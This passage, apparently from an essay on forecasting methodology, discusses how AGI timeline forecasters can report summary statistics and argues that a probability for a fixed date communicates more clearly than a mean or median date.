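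Forecasters should then label the summary they choose. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler mention that the Bank of England's inflation report gives the mean, the median and the mode. An AGI forecaster who gives "never" a probability π above zero can't report a finite plain mean, but can follow Lewis's advice in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* to name the statistic occasionally and to mention any non-negligible chance of "never".

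If there is room for only one figure, a probability for a fixed date seems better than any kind of average date. "A 60% chance within five years" is short, remains finite whatever π is, and can be checked on a known day. It can also show more clearly how far two people disagree. In the earlier exponential example, forecasters with a π of 40% and 49% have medians more than 15 years apart, which sounds like a serious dispute, but their probabilities of AGI within ten years are 45% and 38%. However, the forecaster has to guess which date the listener cares about. Someone planning a four-year project learns little from a probability for the next ten years.
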